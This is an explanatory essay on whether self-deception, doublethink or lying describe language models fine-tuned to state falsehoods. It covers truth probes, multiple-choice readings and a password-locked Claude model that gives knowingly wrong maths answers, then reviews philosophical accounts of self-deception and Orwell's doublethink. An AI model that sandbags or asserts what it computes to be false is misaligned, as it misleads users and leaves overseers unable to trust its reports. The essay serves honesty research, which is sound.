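# Self-deception and doublethink as models of AI systems trained to contradict what they know

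## What does it mean for a model to say one thing and compute another?

Self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because of a motive or an emotion. Doublethink, George Orwell's word, means holding two contradictory beliefs and accepting both because an authority demands it. Both ideas are about people, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to report something in language models, the programs behind chatbots, that might be described in the same way. After further training, a model fluently states a falsehood whenever someone asks about it, while other measurements of the same model remain consistent with the truth. It is an open question whether any human condition (self-deception, doublethink, plain lying, acting a part) describes such a model well enough to predict what it will do in situations its training didn't cover.

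### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a document, over billions or trillions of examples. It learns facts because they help it predict, without anyone entering them one by one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding long multiplication. Similarly, a network that predicts physics textbooks well will have learned that water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

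Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant, mostly by two methods. Fine-tuning on examples continues the training on a smaller set of prompts paired with desired answers, and shifts the weights until those answers become probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about coffee beans. One model immediately gives the wrong answer, "sugar cube", while another considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing before answering correctly.

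Neither method contains an instruction to believe anything. Fine-tuning on "water boils at 90 °C" favours whatever change in the weights makes that sentence more likely, and several different changes could produce the same output. The stored fact might change. The network might also keep the fact but learn to misreport it, or shift towards imitating a character who would say it.

### The pan at 95 °C

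An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a model knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, meaning that it gives this figure when asked and correctly answers kitchen and chemistry questions that depend on it. Someone then fine-tunes it on a few thousand short exchanges in which the answer is always 90 °C, and it now replies "90 °C" when a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. The user then asks whether a pan of water on a stove at sea level is boiling if the thermometer in it reads 95 °C.

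Suppose a model is asked whether water at 95 °C is boiling. The answer is yes if water boils at 90 °C and no if it boils at 100 °C. The question doesn't include the boiling point, so the model has to supply one, and it could supply either. A model that replies "No, it needs another five degrees" has relied on 100 °C, the figure it contradicts when asked directly for the boiling point.

A model's assertion disposition is how it tends to answer direct questions about a claim. Its inference disposition is what it tends to treat as true when answering questions that depend on the claim. Before the fine-tuning, both were consistent with 100 °C. Afterwards, the model tends to answer 90 °C when asked directly, but its inference disposition may or may not have changed to match.

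Water in an open pan doesn't normally get hotter than its boiling point, so if water boiled at 90 °C, the thermometer shouldn't show 95 °C. A model that had thoroughly absorbed the false figure might well answer that the thermometer could be wrong, but it still wouldn't answer that the pan needs more heat. False facts tend to raise questions like this without answering them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply false facts can take hold in models. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which leaves open whether the year changes length or something keeps it the same. They wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, which settles some of these questions in advance.

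A "no" to the pan question means little unless the model could solve such problems before the fine-tuning, so experimenters put the same questions to the original model and compare. A model's inferences can also rely on the false claim. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

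### How researchers take the readings

The simplest test is to ask the model an open question. The replies are free text, so researchers usually have a second language model sort them. Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each reply better fitted the true or the false version, and they discarded ambiguous replies. Open answers show what the model is disposed to assert, which is what the fine-tuning targeted, so a false reply mostly confirms that the training worked.

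Multiple-choice probabilities provide a little more evidence of what a model computes. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and an experimenter can read these probabilities without having the model write anything. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers from five grades of wrongness. They then gave the models new questions and asked them to reply with a letter only. Each question had six options, the true answer and one wrong answer from each grade. They recorded the probability of each letter, rotated the options until each had appeared at every letter, and averaged the results for each option to cancel any general bias towards a letter such as "A".

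It would be telling if the boiling-point model answered "90 °C" to an open question but gave a high probability to the letter beside 100 °C in a multiple-choice one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a split of this kind in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. After fine-tuning, its written answers were about as wrong as its training data, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. This is suggestive, but a multiple-choice item is still a direct question about the claim. Because the training answers were ordinary prose, part of the split could come from a habit of answering falsely in prose that doesn't carry over to lettered options.

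Downstream questions, such as the one about the pan, test the inference disposition. Slocum and colleagues wrote questions several steps removed from the fact. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F), they asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these questions includes the baking temperature, but the answer to each should shift if the model treats 450 °F as normal.

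Researchers also test models by challenging their claims. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models that play historical figures such as Darwin. They placed a false claim in the model's previous turn and replied with a fixed line, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then decided whether the next reply maintained the claim. Slocum and colleagues used stronger challenges. In one test, they told the model that its fine-tuning had contained a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

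Backing down is ambiguous, though, because a model may back down from any claim, true or false. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged true statements in the same way, and the models they had fine-tuned to play historical figures stood by them only about 65% of the time. So if the boiling-point model gives up 90 °C under pressure, we also need to know how often it gives up facts that its training didn't target.

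### Truth probes

Unlike the instruments described so far, which rely on the model's output, a truth probe uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a sentence. The probe is a simple classifier that uses such a list to score how strongly the model represents the sentence as true. Much of the later work draws on a version that Marks and Tegmark (2023) developed in *The Geometry of Truth*.

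The procedure starts with plain statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). The experimenter runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the full stop, where the network appears to gather up information about the whole sentence. Write μ⁺ for the average activations of the true statements and μ⁻ for the average of the false ones. The difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ is then a direction in the space of activations. A new sentence with activations x gets the score

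p(x) = σ(θ · x),

where θ · x measures how far x lies along that direction and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Other researchers find the direction with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting items into two classes. Either way the probe leaves the model itself untouched.

Marks and Tegmark had reason to doubt that a direction found with cities and numbers would work for anything else, since earlier probes had failed on statements that merely contained the word "not". A probe might also respond to likely wording rather than to truth. Negated sentences help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta, gave "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city sentences, truth and likelihood correlated at −0.63, so a probe that only followed likely wording would tend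 to label true sentences false and false ones true. Marks and Tegmark also got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false by altering the activations directly. Researchers still disagree about whether probes of this kind track truth or something that usually accompanies it.

A raw score means little by itself, partly because the chat format around a sentence shifts the score. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. On that scale, a score of 0.1 for "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" would mean that the model represents the sentence much like other false statements, and 0.9 would mean that it represents the sentence much like true ones. The score gives a position relative to those two averages, so 0.4 does not mean 40% confidence.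 They also retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that the probe measures.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know how the true fact fares against the implanted one, so they used a margin, which they call the surviving belief in the true fact:

surviving belief = (mean score of the true statements − mean score of the false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

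If the boiling-point model writes "90 °C" and this number is still large, the network ranks 100 °C above 90 °C. If the number is zero, the network ranks them equally, and if it is negative, the network ranks 90 °C higher.

Different ways of measuring the same model can give conflicting results. In the experiments with graded wrong answers, the open replies followed the training data, while the multiple-choice probabilities followed the truth. The probe didn't clearly fit either pattern, and as the training answers became more wrong, it got worse at separating answers of that kind from true ones. "Saying one thing and computing another" is therefore a simplification, because the model may not compute a single answer that its words could contradict.

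### What "belief" can mean for a model

Saying that a model believes something is shorthand for a pattern in its answers, inferences and internal readings, and does not imply that the model has a mind. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in much the same way and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that one can predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree, which they call belief depth. They assess how far an implanted claim spreads to related reasoning, whether it survives challenge, and how closely the network's representation of it resembles that of ordinary knowledge. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and then there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the 90 °C claim.

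The word "lie" is used just as loosely. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts any statement as a lie if the model that generates it believes it is false, whether or not there is an intent to deceive. Applying this definition requires evidence of what the model believes, which is sometimes easy to find. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered certain multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was neutral and incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant harm, so it clearly had the knowledge.

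Wang and colleagues' password experiment is closer to the boiling-point case. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics at the level of a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model gave wrong answers by default, and they admit that this allows other interpretations. The model might believe its wrong answers. Its beliefs might depend on the context, so that none counts as what it generally believes. Or it might be "confused", and fail to register that an answer is false while writing it.

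They think the evidence favours the view that the model knows its wrong solutions are wrong, but doesn't settle it. When they quoted the model's solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements, it sorted them well (0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also had the model write the user's next message. That message led to an admission of error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones, which considerably weakens this second result.

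It is unclear whether the trained words even amount to an assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a puzzle due to the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means vouching that you believe it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" off a worksheet doesn't vouch for believing it. A model that answers "90 °C" because of its fine-tuning might resemble the pupil, or it might resemble a speaker making an ordinary assertion.

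### Why the choice of human comparison matters

Suppose three people tell a cook that water boils at 90 °C. One is lying. Another has deceived himself, perhaps because he once staked his reputation on the figure. The third believed it was 100 °C until she read a bad textbook. They all give the same answer, but the cook shouldn't expect them to behave the same way afterwards.

The woman with the bad textbook says that a pan of water at 95 °C is boiling, is puzzled that its surface is calm, and probably stops believing the textbook's figure after watching a few pans. The liar may also say that the pan is boiling, to keep his story consistent, but at home he waits for 100 °C before adding pasta. His lie also gives us a reason to recheck his other statements, which an honest mistake about water would not.

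The stakes are similar for a model. If fine-tuning has changed something like its belief about water, the errors should stay near cooking and physics. If fine-tuning has produced something more like a liar, problems could appear in conversations unrelated to water. Marks and colleagues give a reason to think such comparisons with people might apply to models. On their account, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, so the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer. A liar could answer "90 °C", but so could a joker or a badly taught student, and training should pull the model towards whichever character best fits the examples. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The model might also match no human type, using one boiling point for direct questions and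 another for questions about pans, with nothing connecting the two.

The self-deceiver is the hardest of the three people to predict. He sincerely defends 90 °C and blames the thermometer, and he may find reasons not to look at the pan, as though some part of him knows what he would see. Whether he would call the water boiling depends on whether he has lost the true belief or still holds it alongside the false one, and philosophers disagree about that.

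## How can people deceive themselves, and must they hold two contradictory beliefs?

The obvious model for self-deception is one person deceiving another. A seller who knows that a car has been in a crash intentionally gets the buyer to believe that it hasn't. If self-deception works the same way, the man who staked his reputation on water boiling at 90 °C is both deceiver and deceived, because he knows that it boils at 100 °C and intentionally gets himself to believe that it boils at 90 °C.

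According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), this traditional model separates self-deception from honest error, since someone who misreads a thermometer doesn't mean to fool himself. It also explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible for what they believe. However, it seems to make self-deception impossible.

### The static and dynamic paradoxes

In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) traces the puzzle of self-deception to two assumptions about the word "deceive". One is that A deceives B into believing a claim, p, only if A knows, or at least truly believes, that p is false (not-p). A car seller who lies to a buyer still knows the truth while the buyer believes the lie. If self-deception follows the same pattern, a person who starts out believing not-p comes to believe p as well, and holds both beliefs at once. This is the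 dual-belief requirement. The static paradox is that nobody seems able to hold both beliefs, at least while aware of both.

How paradoxical it is to hold contradictory beliefs depends on what exactly the person believes. Almost everyone has beliefs that can't all be true together. I may believe that a meeting is the day after a holiday, that the holiday is on Monday and that the meeting is on Wednesday, because I haven't put the three together. It would be much stranger to accept the single statement "my wife is faithful and my wife is not faithful". The dual-belief requirement falls between these cases, because the self-deceiver must believe p and believe not-p but need not believe the single statement "p and not-p". Mele points out that although p and not-p can't both be true, it doesn't follow that nobody can believe each of them. He leaves open whether some people do, but denies that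 self-deception requires it.

The dynamic paradox comes from the assumption that deception is always intentional. People usually know what they are intentionally doing, so a self-deceiver would know that he was trying to make himself believe something false. The buyer would be unlikely to believe the lie about the car if he had heard the seller plan it, and a self-deceiver is always in that position because he plans the lie himself.

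A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception can't happen. Most think it plainly does, so they change the model. Intentionalists keep the intention to deceive but separate the deceiver from the deceived, either over time or within the mind. Others drop the intention, the requirement that a person hold two contradictory beliefs, or both.

### Dividing the deceiver from the deceived

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who takes part in something illegal, then destroys the records and plants false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget within a few months that she did so. When investigators look into the matter a year later, she has forgotten. She reads her own false evidence and sincerely concludes that she wasn't involved.

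A person can trick herself into a false belief without ever holding two contradictory beliefs at once. She believes the truth at the start and the falsehood at the end, and by the time the trick works, she has forgotten it. In some cases she doesn't need to forget. An atheist who decides that belief in God is the safer bet might attend services and keep religious company until she believes. She might still remember why she began, and thank God for leading her to the truth this way. In both cases, an ordinary process produces the belief without supervision, such as the decay of memory or the tendency to believe what one practises.

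These cases are possible, but they don't look much like ordinary self-deception, which often happens on the spot. A philosopher may convince herself that her article is excellent while she is reading the sound criticisms in the rejection letter, with no time to forget anything. The official's case also may not be self-deception at all. Mele describes a forgetful prankster, Ike, who falsely writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, then reads the entry weeks later and believes it. Mele counts this as intentionally deceiving oneself, though in an untypical way. The philosopher Robert Audi, in a commentary published with Mele's article, calls it merely self-caused deception. A person might do something similar for money, and once he had forgotten, he would be in the same state as anyone who trusts a record that happens to be wrong.

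Audi adds that if he is self-deceived, an exact replica of him would be self-deceived from the moment of its creation, even though it has no past in which to have deceived itself. If he is right, self-deception depends on a person's current state, whereas on Mele's account it depends on how the person came to the belief. This difference explains much of the later disagreement, because a person may come to a false belief through biased reasoning alone, while the resulting state often looks like a conflict.

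The alternative is to divide the mind at a single time. Donald Davidson's version requires the least division, only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. David Pears made the deceiving part a separate centre of agency. Amélie Rorty went further and proposed a fairly independent sub-agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

On Davidson's view, people can believe p and not-p without combining them, but self-deception also needs a boundary between the two beliefs because the true one helps to cause the false one. For example, a Nazi official who deceives himself about his part in serious evil wants to believe that he isn't involved because he recognises that he is. Without that recognition, he would have nothing to deceive himself about. So the true belief has to remain and keep motivating him, and the deception can succeed only if he doesn't notice this.

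That requires a lot of the boundary, which has to let the true belief motivate the deception while preventing the same belief from exposing it. A stronger division makes this easier to picture. But if one part of the official has its own beliefs and plans and tricks another part, this may no longer be self-deception. Mele raises this doubt about supposed cases of multiple personality, which might be closer to one agent deceiving another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even intentionalists seem to agree that an account shouldn't invent mental divisions that we don't already need to explain other behaviour. Some research suggests that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of it, which would make the hidden part less of an invention. Several philosophers, however, doubt that the findings apply to self-deception.

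Everyday speech may make divided minds seem more plausible than they are. John Barnden, another commentator on Mele's article, argues that when people say "part of me knew", they are using a metaphor. The phrase is a convenient way to describe someone in conflict and doesn't commit us to real parts that know things and trick each other.

### Mele's account

Mele rejects both assumptions about the word "deceive". In "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" means only "mistaken". Mele once told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk, which he believed but which was false. In this weaker sense he deceived his son without intending to. Self-deception could likewise mean causing oneself to be mistaken, provided that a motive explains the mistake.

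Mele's main example is Sam, who has believed for years, on good evidence, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Then she starts coming home late about two nights a week and finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that people have seen her with a Mr Jones at a theatre and a local lounge. Sam still believes, falsely, that she is faithful.

He could manage this in several ways. He may reason that a woman having an affair would hide it, and so take her public meetings with Jones as evidence of innocence. He may ask Sally to explain her absences and accept an explanation that wouldn't satisfy a neutral listener. His attention may drift towards happier memories. He may set out to investigate impartially, but find obscure signs of her fidelity while missing obvious signs of the affair. He never needs to believe that she is unfaithful, or plan to make himself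 believe that she isn't.

Mele's account avoids the paradox of how people could fall for a trick they know they are playing on themselves, because it does not require them to intend any deception. People make biased judgments unintentionally, even when they have nothing at stake. They tend to think that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, for example, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. They also look for evidence that confirms a hypothesis more readily than for evidence against it. On Mele's account, a wish can trigger such biases by making favourable facts more vivid and by influencing which hypothesis a person tests.

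Mele supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the link than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In a study where the supposed danger was modest, the gap between the women disappeared. This is good evidence that a motive can affect what people believe, but it doesn't show how. The threatened women may have searched harder for flaws or read less carefully. The results can be explained without assuming that they first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

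Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives six conditions. A person who meets all of them enters self-deception in acquiring the belief that p:

1. The belief that p is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on p, or seems to, in a way that some motive biases.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence that the person has at the time supports not-p better than p.
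5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. The person reaches the belief through reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

The conditions are jointly sufficient, but Mele doesn't claim that each is necessary. For instance, he thinks people can deceive themselves without meeting the fourth. A campaign worker who hopes her candidate isn't sexist may gather evidence so selectively that what she finds does favour him, even though she could easily have found evidence against him.

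Mele added the fifth and sixth conditions later to meet objections. Dion Scott-Kakures imagined a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of food falling into its bowl and runs to the kitchen. Hunger biased what the cat heard, but few people would call the cat self-deceived, and the sixth condition excludes it. The condition also excludes Richard Holton's example of a person who cheerfully admits to ignoring certain facts because they would spoil a belief she cherishes. She is wilfully ignorant, but makes no mistake about herself. If Sam meets all six conditions, he says that Sally is faithful and believes it, but he also suspects that he might be wrong, and both the belief and the suspicion affect what he does. His mistake about himself is to think that he has weighed the evidence fairly.

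### Why some wishes and not others?

People want many things to be true but come to believe only some of them. Don, another of Mele's characters, wanted his article to be ready for publication, but he spent another week looking for objections to it. After a journal rejected it, he wanted the referees to be wrong. Suppose this wish was no stronger than the earlier one and the evidence for it no better. This time, though, he believed what he wanted to. Intentionalists such as José Luis Bermúdez would explain the difference by saying that Don intended to produce the belief the second time but not the first.

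Mele replies that the intention itself then needs explaining. Whatever led Don to form it after the rejection and not before might explain the bias directly. Perhaps he badly wanted to avoid submitting a flawed article and cared much less about misjudging the referees.

Mele makes the suggestion more precise with a theory that combines work by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. Someone testing a hypothesis p stops on reaching one of two thresholds. The acceptance threshold is the least confidence in p needed to believe it, and the rejection threshold is the least confidence in its falsity needed to believe not-p. Each threshold is higher the more harmful the mistake it guards against would be, relative to the effort of getting more information. If wrongly believing p would do little harm and wrongly believing not-p would do a lot, the person needs only a little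 evidence to believe p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its makers don't exploit farmers. If he wrongly decides that they do, he gives up a pleasure that no other chocolate gives him. If he wrongly decides that they don't, he loses very little, so weak evidence reassures him. But if Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would lose his credibility by eating the wrong chocolate. He would want the makers to be innocent just as much as before, but he would demand better evidence.

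The theory also covers people who deceive themselves into believing something unwelcome. A jealous husband may fear being fooled so much that wrongly trusting his wife seems worse to him than wrongly suspecting her. Weak evidence then convinces him that she is having an affair, even though he doesn't want it to be true.

Bermúdez objects that someone could have these motives and costs and still accept the facts. That is true, but someone can also intend to deceive themselves and fail, so his own explanation has a similar gap.

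W. J. Talbott gives a more developed argument for intention, also in a commentary on Mele's article. He agrees that self-deceivers don't aim to deceive themselves, but he thinks they intentionally bias their own thinking. Suppose a person would rather believe p than not believe it, whether or not p is true. Then, on some fairly ordinary assumptions, biasing her thinking towards p raises her expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A standard model of rational choice predicts that, if she has the choice, she will at least try to bias her thinking this way.

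Mele doubts that self-deception is usually a choice. In his example, Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, lingers over photographs of him playing with her and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She eventually believes, wrongly, that she was his favourite. She chose to look at the photographs because they comforted her, with no thought of what she would come to believe. This account seems right about Beth, but it is less convincing about the self-deceivers whom Talbott stresses, who ingeniously resist the suggestion that a wish explains their belief. They seem to be protecting something, and being drawn to comforting thoughts doesn't obviously explain that.

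### Tension

In a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen says that she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her quiz results and says she doesn't need to. She rushes off when her teacher tries to catch her after class, and she ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance" because she dreads opening it. Many philosophers who consider cases like this conclude that Ellen knows she is doing badly. If they are right, an account on which she simply holds a biased belief leaves out this knowledge, which is the most striking feature of the case.

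Audi describes a case that meets Mele's first four conditions without any conflict of this sort. He imagines wanting to believe that mechanical failure caused a plane crash, and looking for people who agree. But one person he asks, Eva, thinks it was a bomb and persuades him with a plausible argument. His biased search has led him to a false belief that his total evidence doesn't support, but he seems to have made an ordinary mistake, and he may be settled in his belief with nothing to avoid.

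Mele's fifth condition requires that the person consciously suspects the truth, and he thinks this suspicion is enough to explain behaviour like Ellen's. If she thinks there is a fair chance that the email contains bad news, she has a reason to feel dread and to leave it alone, even if she doesn't know what it says. Mele still denies that every self-deceiver feels such tension, and he counts bigots who have no doubts as self-deceived if they meet his original conditions.

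Kent Bach thinks self-deception is mainly a matter of avoiding certain thoughts. A belief is a lasting disposition that normally produces the corresponding thought, a passing event, whenever the subject comes up. A betrayed husband may regularly ask his wife where she has been because deep down he believes she is unfaithful, yet never let himself think it. Whenever he is about to, he fills his mind with her displays of affection. Bach agrees with Mele that the husband could deceive himself without holding the true belief, but would not call him self-deceived if the matter hardly ever came to mind.

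The hardest cases for Mele are those in which people's behaviour conflicts sharply with what they believe. Rorty described a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, who believes she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters suggesting that she will soon be gone. Mele thinks she might only believe there is a significant chance that she is ill. That would explain the will, since people who are only worried also make wills. It explains the letters less well, and it becomes a weaker explanation the more she behaves like someone who is certain she is dying.

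Philosophers also disagree about whether to call such a person self-deceived. Funkhouser and Gendler, among others, say that people who wholeheartedly believe the falsehood are self-deluded, and that real self-deceivers are in conflict. Kevin Lynch replies that a person who knows the truth and avoids thinking about it hardly seems deceived, and is closer to an escapist. Funkhouser has suggested that the disagreement is partly about which cases are typical, a question no experiment could settle.

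### What if the self-deceiver doesn't really believe it?

Suppose that Androvna's will and letters do show that she believes she has cancer, yet she sincerely says she doesn't. She need not hold contradictory beliefs if her denial comes from something other than a belief that she is well.

Audi holds that self-deceivers sincerely avow something they do not believe. On his account, Androvna unconsciously believes that she has cancer, and this belief guides her when she writes her will. She sincerely affirms that she is well, and would do so again if anyone asked, but she does not believe it. She looks a lot like a believer because sincere affirmation is a main element of believing something.

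Tamar Gendler proposes that self-deceivers pretend the false claim is true rather than believe it. A pretence can guide actions as well as speech. Androvna might plan next year's research and accept invitations as if she were well, much as people act within a game of make-believe. But a pretence is less sensitive to evidence than a belief, and where it doesn't guide her, she acts on the true belief, which is again unconscious. Unlike an actor, who knows that he isn't Hamlet, she doesn't recognise the belief that her pretence covers.

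Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández hold that the self-deceiver is mistaken about her own beliefs. On this account, Androvna believes that she has cancer, but she also believes that she believes she doesn't. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, because one is about her body and the other is about her mind. She is sincere but wrong when she reports what she believes, because her words express the false belief about her mind. The behaviour that goes against her words comes from the true belief about her body.

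Lynch and Mele object that if self-deceivers never believe the welcome falsehood, they aren't deceived. Funkhouser and Fernández have the best answer, because on their account Androvna does have a false belief about herself. If she only avows or pretends that she is well, it is harder to say how she is deceived, unless not knowing what she really believes is enough.

Eric Schwitzgebel's work on belief suggests that there may be no fact about whether Androvna believes she has cancer, though all of these accounts assume there is one. Someone who fully believed she was well would say so, feel calm, plan accordingly and be surprised by a bad test result. Androvna fits only part of this pattern. She may be what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", so that it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say she believes she is well. José Eduardo Porcher applies this to self-deception and recommends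 describing the person's dispositions without attributing either belief. Androvna is disposed to say she is well and to act in some ways as if she were ill. On this view, she can't accurately report which she believes, because there is no settled answer. Sophie Archer thinks this gives up on ordinary language too soon, since we already have words such as "hope", "suspicion" and "anxiety" for people in her position.

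Chi Yin Chan and Darrell Rowbottom argue that a self-deceiver's confidence can change over time. In their example, a husband is confident that his wife is faithful until he comes across threatening evidence. His confidence collapses, and he realises how much he wants her to be faithful. In despair, he turns his attention to the signs of her love, and he becomes more confident than the evidence warrants. What he says and does depends on how confident he is at the time. He may know how confident he is without noticing that fear and longing have affected his confidence more than the evidence has.

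On this account the husband holds both p and not-p, always with some confidence in each. That seems a weak sense of holding contradictory beliefs, since someone who is 80% sure of p and 20% sure of not-p is merely uncertain. Mele, who counts only confidence above 50% as belief, similarly points out that if thinking rain was 10% likely meant believing it would rain, weather forecasts would often leave him believing both that it would rain and that it wouldn't.

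### Two attempts to show both beliefs at once

In *Self-deception* (1979), the psychologists Gur and Sackeim tried to demonstrate self-deception in a laboratory. They set four criteria for it: the person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. The biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, later adopted the same definition.

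In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, 60 undergraduates identified recorded voices, some of which were their own. The experimenters compared the students' answers with their skin conductance, an electrical measure of sweating that tends to rise when people hear their own voice. Some students said that a voice wasn't theirs while their skin responded as if it were, and other measures indicated that they were unaware of the error. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students had recognised the voice at some level, and so held two contradictory beliefs, only one of which they reported.

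The second experiment tested the motive. Before the voice task, another 60 undergraduates experienced either success or failure. Gur and Sackeim reasoned that people who have just failed would rather not be confronted with themselves. As they predicted, the failure group made more mistakes about their own voices, and the success group made more mistakes about other people's.

*Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) found almost exactly the same mismatch between words and skin responses when the voice wasn't the listener's own. This is a serious problem for the self-deception explanation, because the students had no obvious reason to hide an acquaintance's voice from themselves. Skin responses and spoken answers may differ simply because of how recognition works. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations of the evidence about motives. Even if success and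 failure did affect the errors through a motive, that would explain the students' wrong answers without showing that they also believed the right ones.

Mele questions whether the skin response is evidence of belief at all. It may take less to trigger a skin response than to make someone believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is hers. Or she may believe that the voice is familiar, which doesn't contradict her belief that it isn't her own. Gur and Sackeim replied that this comes close to accepting only people's reports as evidence of their beliefs, which would make an unconscious belief impossible to detect. Mele denies this. He accepts that physiological tests and behaviour can be evidence of belief, but argues that these tests don't distinguish a contradictory belief from the alternatives.

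George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tried a different method in 1984. As Mele describes their study, people twice held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer tolerate it. Between the two trials, the experimenters told some of them that greater tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance did. The experimenters found considerable evidence that people tried to shift their tolerance in the direction that meant good news, but most denied having tried when asked.

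If the denials were sincere, these people seem to have fooled themselves about what they were doing. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of them believed they hadn't tried while also believing, without awareness, that they had. Their evidence for the second belief was the shift. Mele replies that the shift requires only a wish for a healthy heart and the belief that a longer or shorter time in the water would be a sign of one. People often don't know why they act as they do. A student may go to law school to win her parents' love and believe, at every level, that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

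Mele can still count the people in the study as self-deceived, because a motive may have led them to a false belief about their own behaviour. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that they had a ready reason to think the change couldn't have been deliberate, since most people think they can't control their pain threshold. To show that they also believed the change was deliberate, an experimenter would need evidence that wouldn't also appear in someone who wanted the good news but didn't know he was working towards it.

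Gur and Sackeim also argue for the dual-belief requirement without relying on either experiment. A narcissist who turns away from signs of failure has to know when to turn away, and they don't see how he could unless he recognised, at some level, what the signs pointed to. Mele replies that evidence can be threatening before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it. A patient may leave a hospital letter unopened because she thinks she might be ill, without believing that she is.

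## How do doublethink, compartmentalization and lip service differ from self-deception?

Sam's wish that his wife is faithful biases how he treats the evidence, and nobody orders him to believe it. Other people contradict what they know because someone with power over them demands it. Some do it with no motive at all, because they have never compared two of their beliefs. An observer who only hears what they say could easily mistake them for self-deceivers.

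### Doublethink and crimestop

In Orwell's *1984*, the ruling Party of Oceania is supposed never to make mistakes, but it makes many and often reverses its policies, so its members have to keep revising what they believe about the past. The Party announces that it will cut the weekly chocolate ration from thirty grams to twenty. A day later, it reports that crowds have thanked Big Brother, its leader, for raising the ration to twenty. Parsons, a dull man, believes the new story without difficulty. Syme, a clever expert on language, believes it too, but he needs doublethink to do so.

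Orwell describes doublethink through the thoughts of his hero, Winston Smith. Someone practising doublethink believes two opinions that he knows contradict each other. He lies carefully while feeling completely truthful. He forgets a fact when it is inconvenient, recalls it when he needs it, and then forgets it again. Finally, he forgets that he has forgotten anything.

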